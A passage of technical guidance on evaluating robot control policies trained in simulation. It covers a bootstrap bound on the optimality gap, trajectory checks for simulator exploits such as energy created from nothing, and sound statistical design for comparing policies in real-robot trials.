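Ĝ = average of (return of reference policy − return of candidate).

If further training in new simulators brings a large gain, the candidate probably relied on features of the simulators it was trained in. If the reference policies are optimal for their simulators, Ĝ is on average at least as large as the candidate's true shortfall from the best policy for the whole distribution of simulators.

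SPOTA finds the upper limit by repeatedly resampling the measured differences with replacement and averaging each sample. If the measured differences average 5 and 5 per cent of the resampled averages fall below 2.7, the limit is 2 × 5 − 2.7 = 7.3. The candidate's true shortfall is then below 7.3 with about 95 per cent confidence.

Training often finds only a local optimum, so a reference policy may do worse than the candidate in some simulators. When this happens, SPOTA uses a better reference policy if it has one, and otherwise counts the difference between the two as zero. Weak reference policies can therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

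The researchers tested policies on a real cart-pole and on a machine that balances a ball on a tilting plate. Policies trained with one fixed set of constants solved both tasks in simulation but failed every real cart-pole trial and all but two of the real ball trials. SPOTA's policies mostly worked on the real machines without further training, but so did those from another method that randomised constants without estimating the gap. The experiment therefore supports randomisation more clearly than the use of the gap as a test. The researchers trained all these policies from scratch with PPO, without gradients through the physics.

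An engineer could apply the same comparison to a fine-tuned policy by fine-tuning copies of it in new simulators. This would not test for an effect that every simulator omits, such as the swimming robot's quadratic drag.

### Signs in the trajectories

Simulated rollouts may show how the fine-tuned policy gets its score. The engineer should compare them with rollouts of the pretrained policy, because every simulator has some harmless oddities that can appear in both.

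| Sign | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies that pass into each other | Depth of overlap at each contact | Wrong friction or motor delay |
| Energy gained from nothing | Rise in mechanical energy minus the work done by the motors | Too much grip or missing drag |
| Abrupt commands | Change in command from one step to the next | Errors that a smooth movement can exploit |
| States far from the data | Distance to the nearest recorded state | Errors in familiar states |

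If a simulated robot's kinetic and potential energy rise by 40 joules while its motors do 25 joules of work, the simulator created the other 15 joules, unless a spring had stored them earlier. It may have done so by pushing a foot out of the floor too hard. This check doesn't catch a floor with too much grip, because a foot that doesn't slide loses no energy to friction. It doesn't catch missing drag either, because the simulator is then failing to remove energy rather than adding it.

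Distance from the data and abrupt commands can both be false alarms, because a policy that has really improved may also reach new states, and a jump may need abrupt commands. The checks can also miss an exploit. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a policy could exploit it with a slightly longer push and still pass all four checks.

Video world models often don't output forces or energies. Objects in their videos can jump from place to place, vanish or pass through each other. The survey of world models describes a *hallucination rate* that counts such impossible transitions. An automatic judge can miss them, so a person should watch some of the highest-scoring videos.

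### Comparing the policies on the robot

After training, the engineer runs the pretrained policy and the chosen fine-tuned checkpoint on the real machine under the same conditions, starting both from the same marked positions. The trials should switch between the two policies in random order, because running all the trials of one policy first would mix its effect with changes in battery charge, motor temperature and wear. The person judging success should not know which policy is running, and every fall or emergency stop counts as a failure.

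Matched starting positions also make the statistics more informative. Suppose the policies again succeed in 24 and 30 of 40 trials, this time from the same 40 positions. If the fine-tuned policy succeeds wherever the pretrained one did and from six more positions, all six disagreements favour it. If the two policies were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same policy only 3 per cent of the time. But if the fine-tuned policy gains 12 positions and loses six, equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 24 per cent of the time. The success rates are identical in both cases, so the engineer should record the result for each position.

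The engineer should report the real gain alongside the gain predicted by the training simulator. If the real return fell, rescoring the recorded rollouts with a trusted reward helps to distinguish errors in the simulator's physics from errors in the reward.

If the interval includes zero, running more trials until it doesn't raises the chance of a false positive. When two policies are equally good, an engineer who checks after every 40 trials, up to 200, and stops at the first apparent difference will find one about 14 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Extra trials are legitimate if the engineer planned them in advance and set a stricter threshold for each check.
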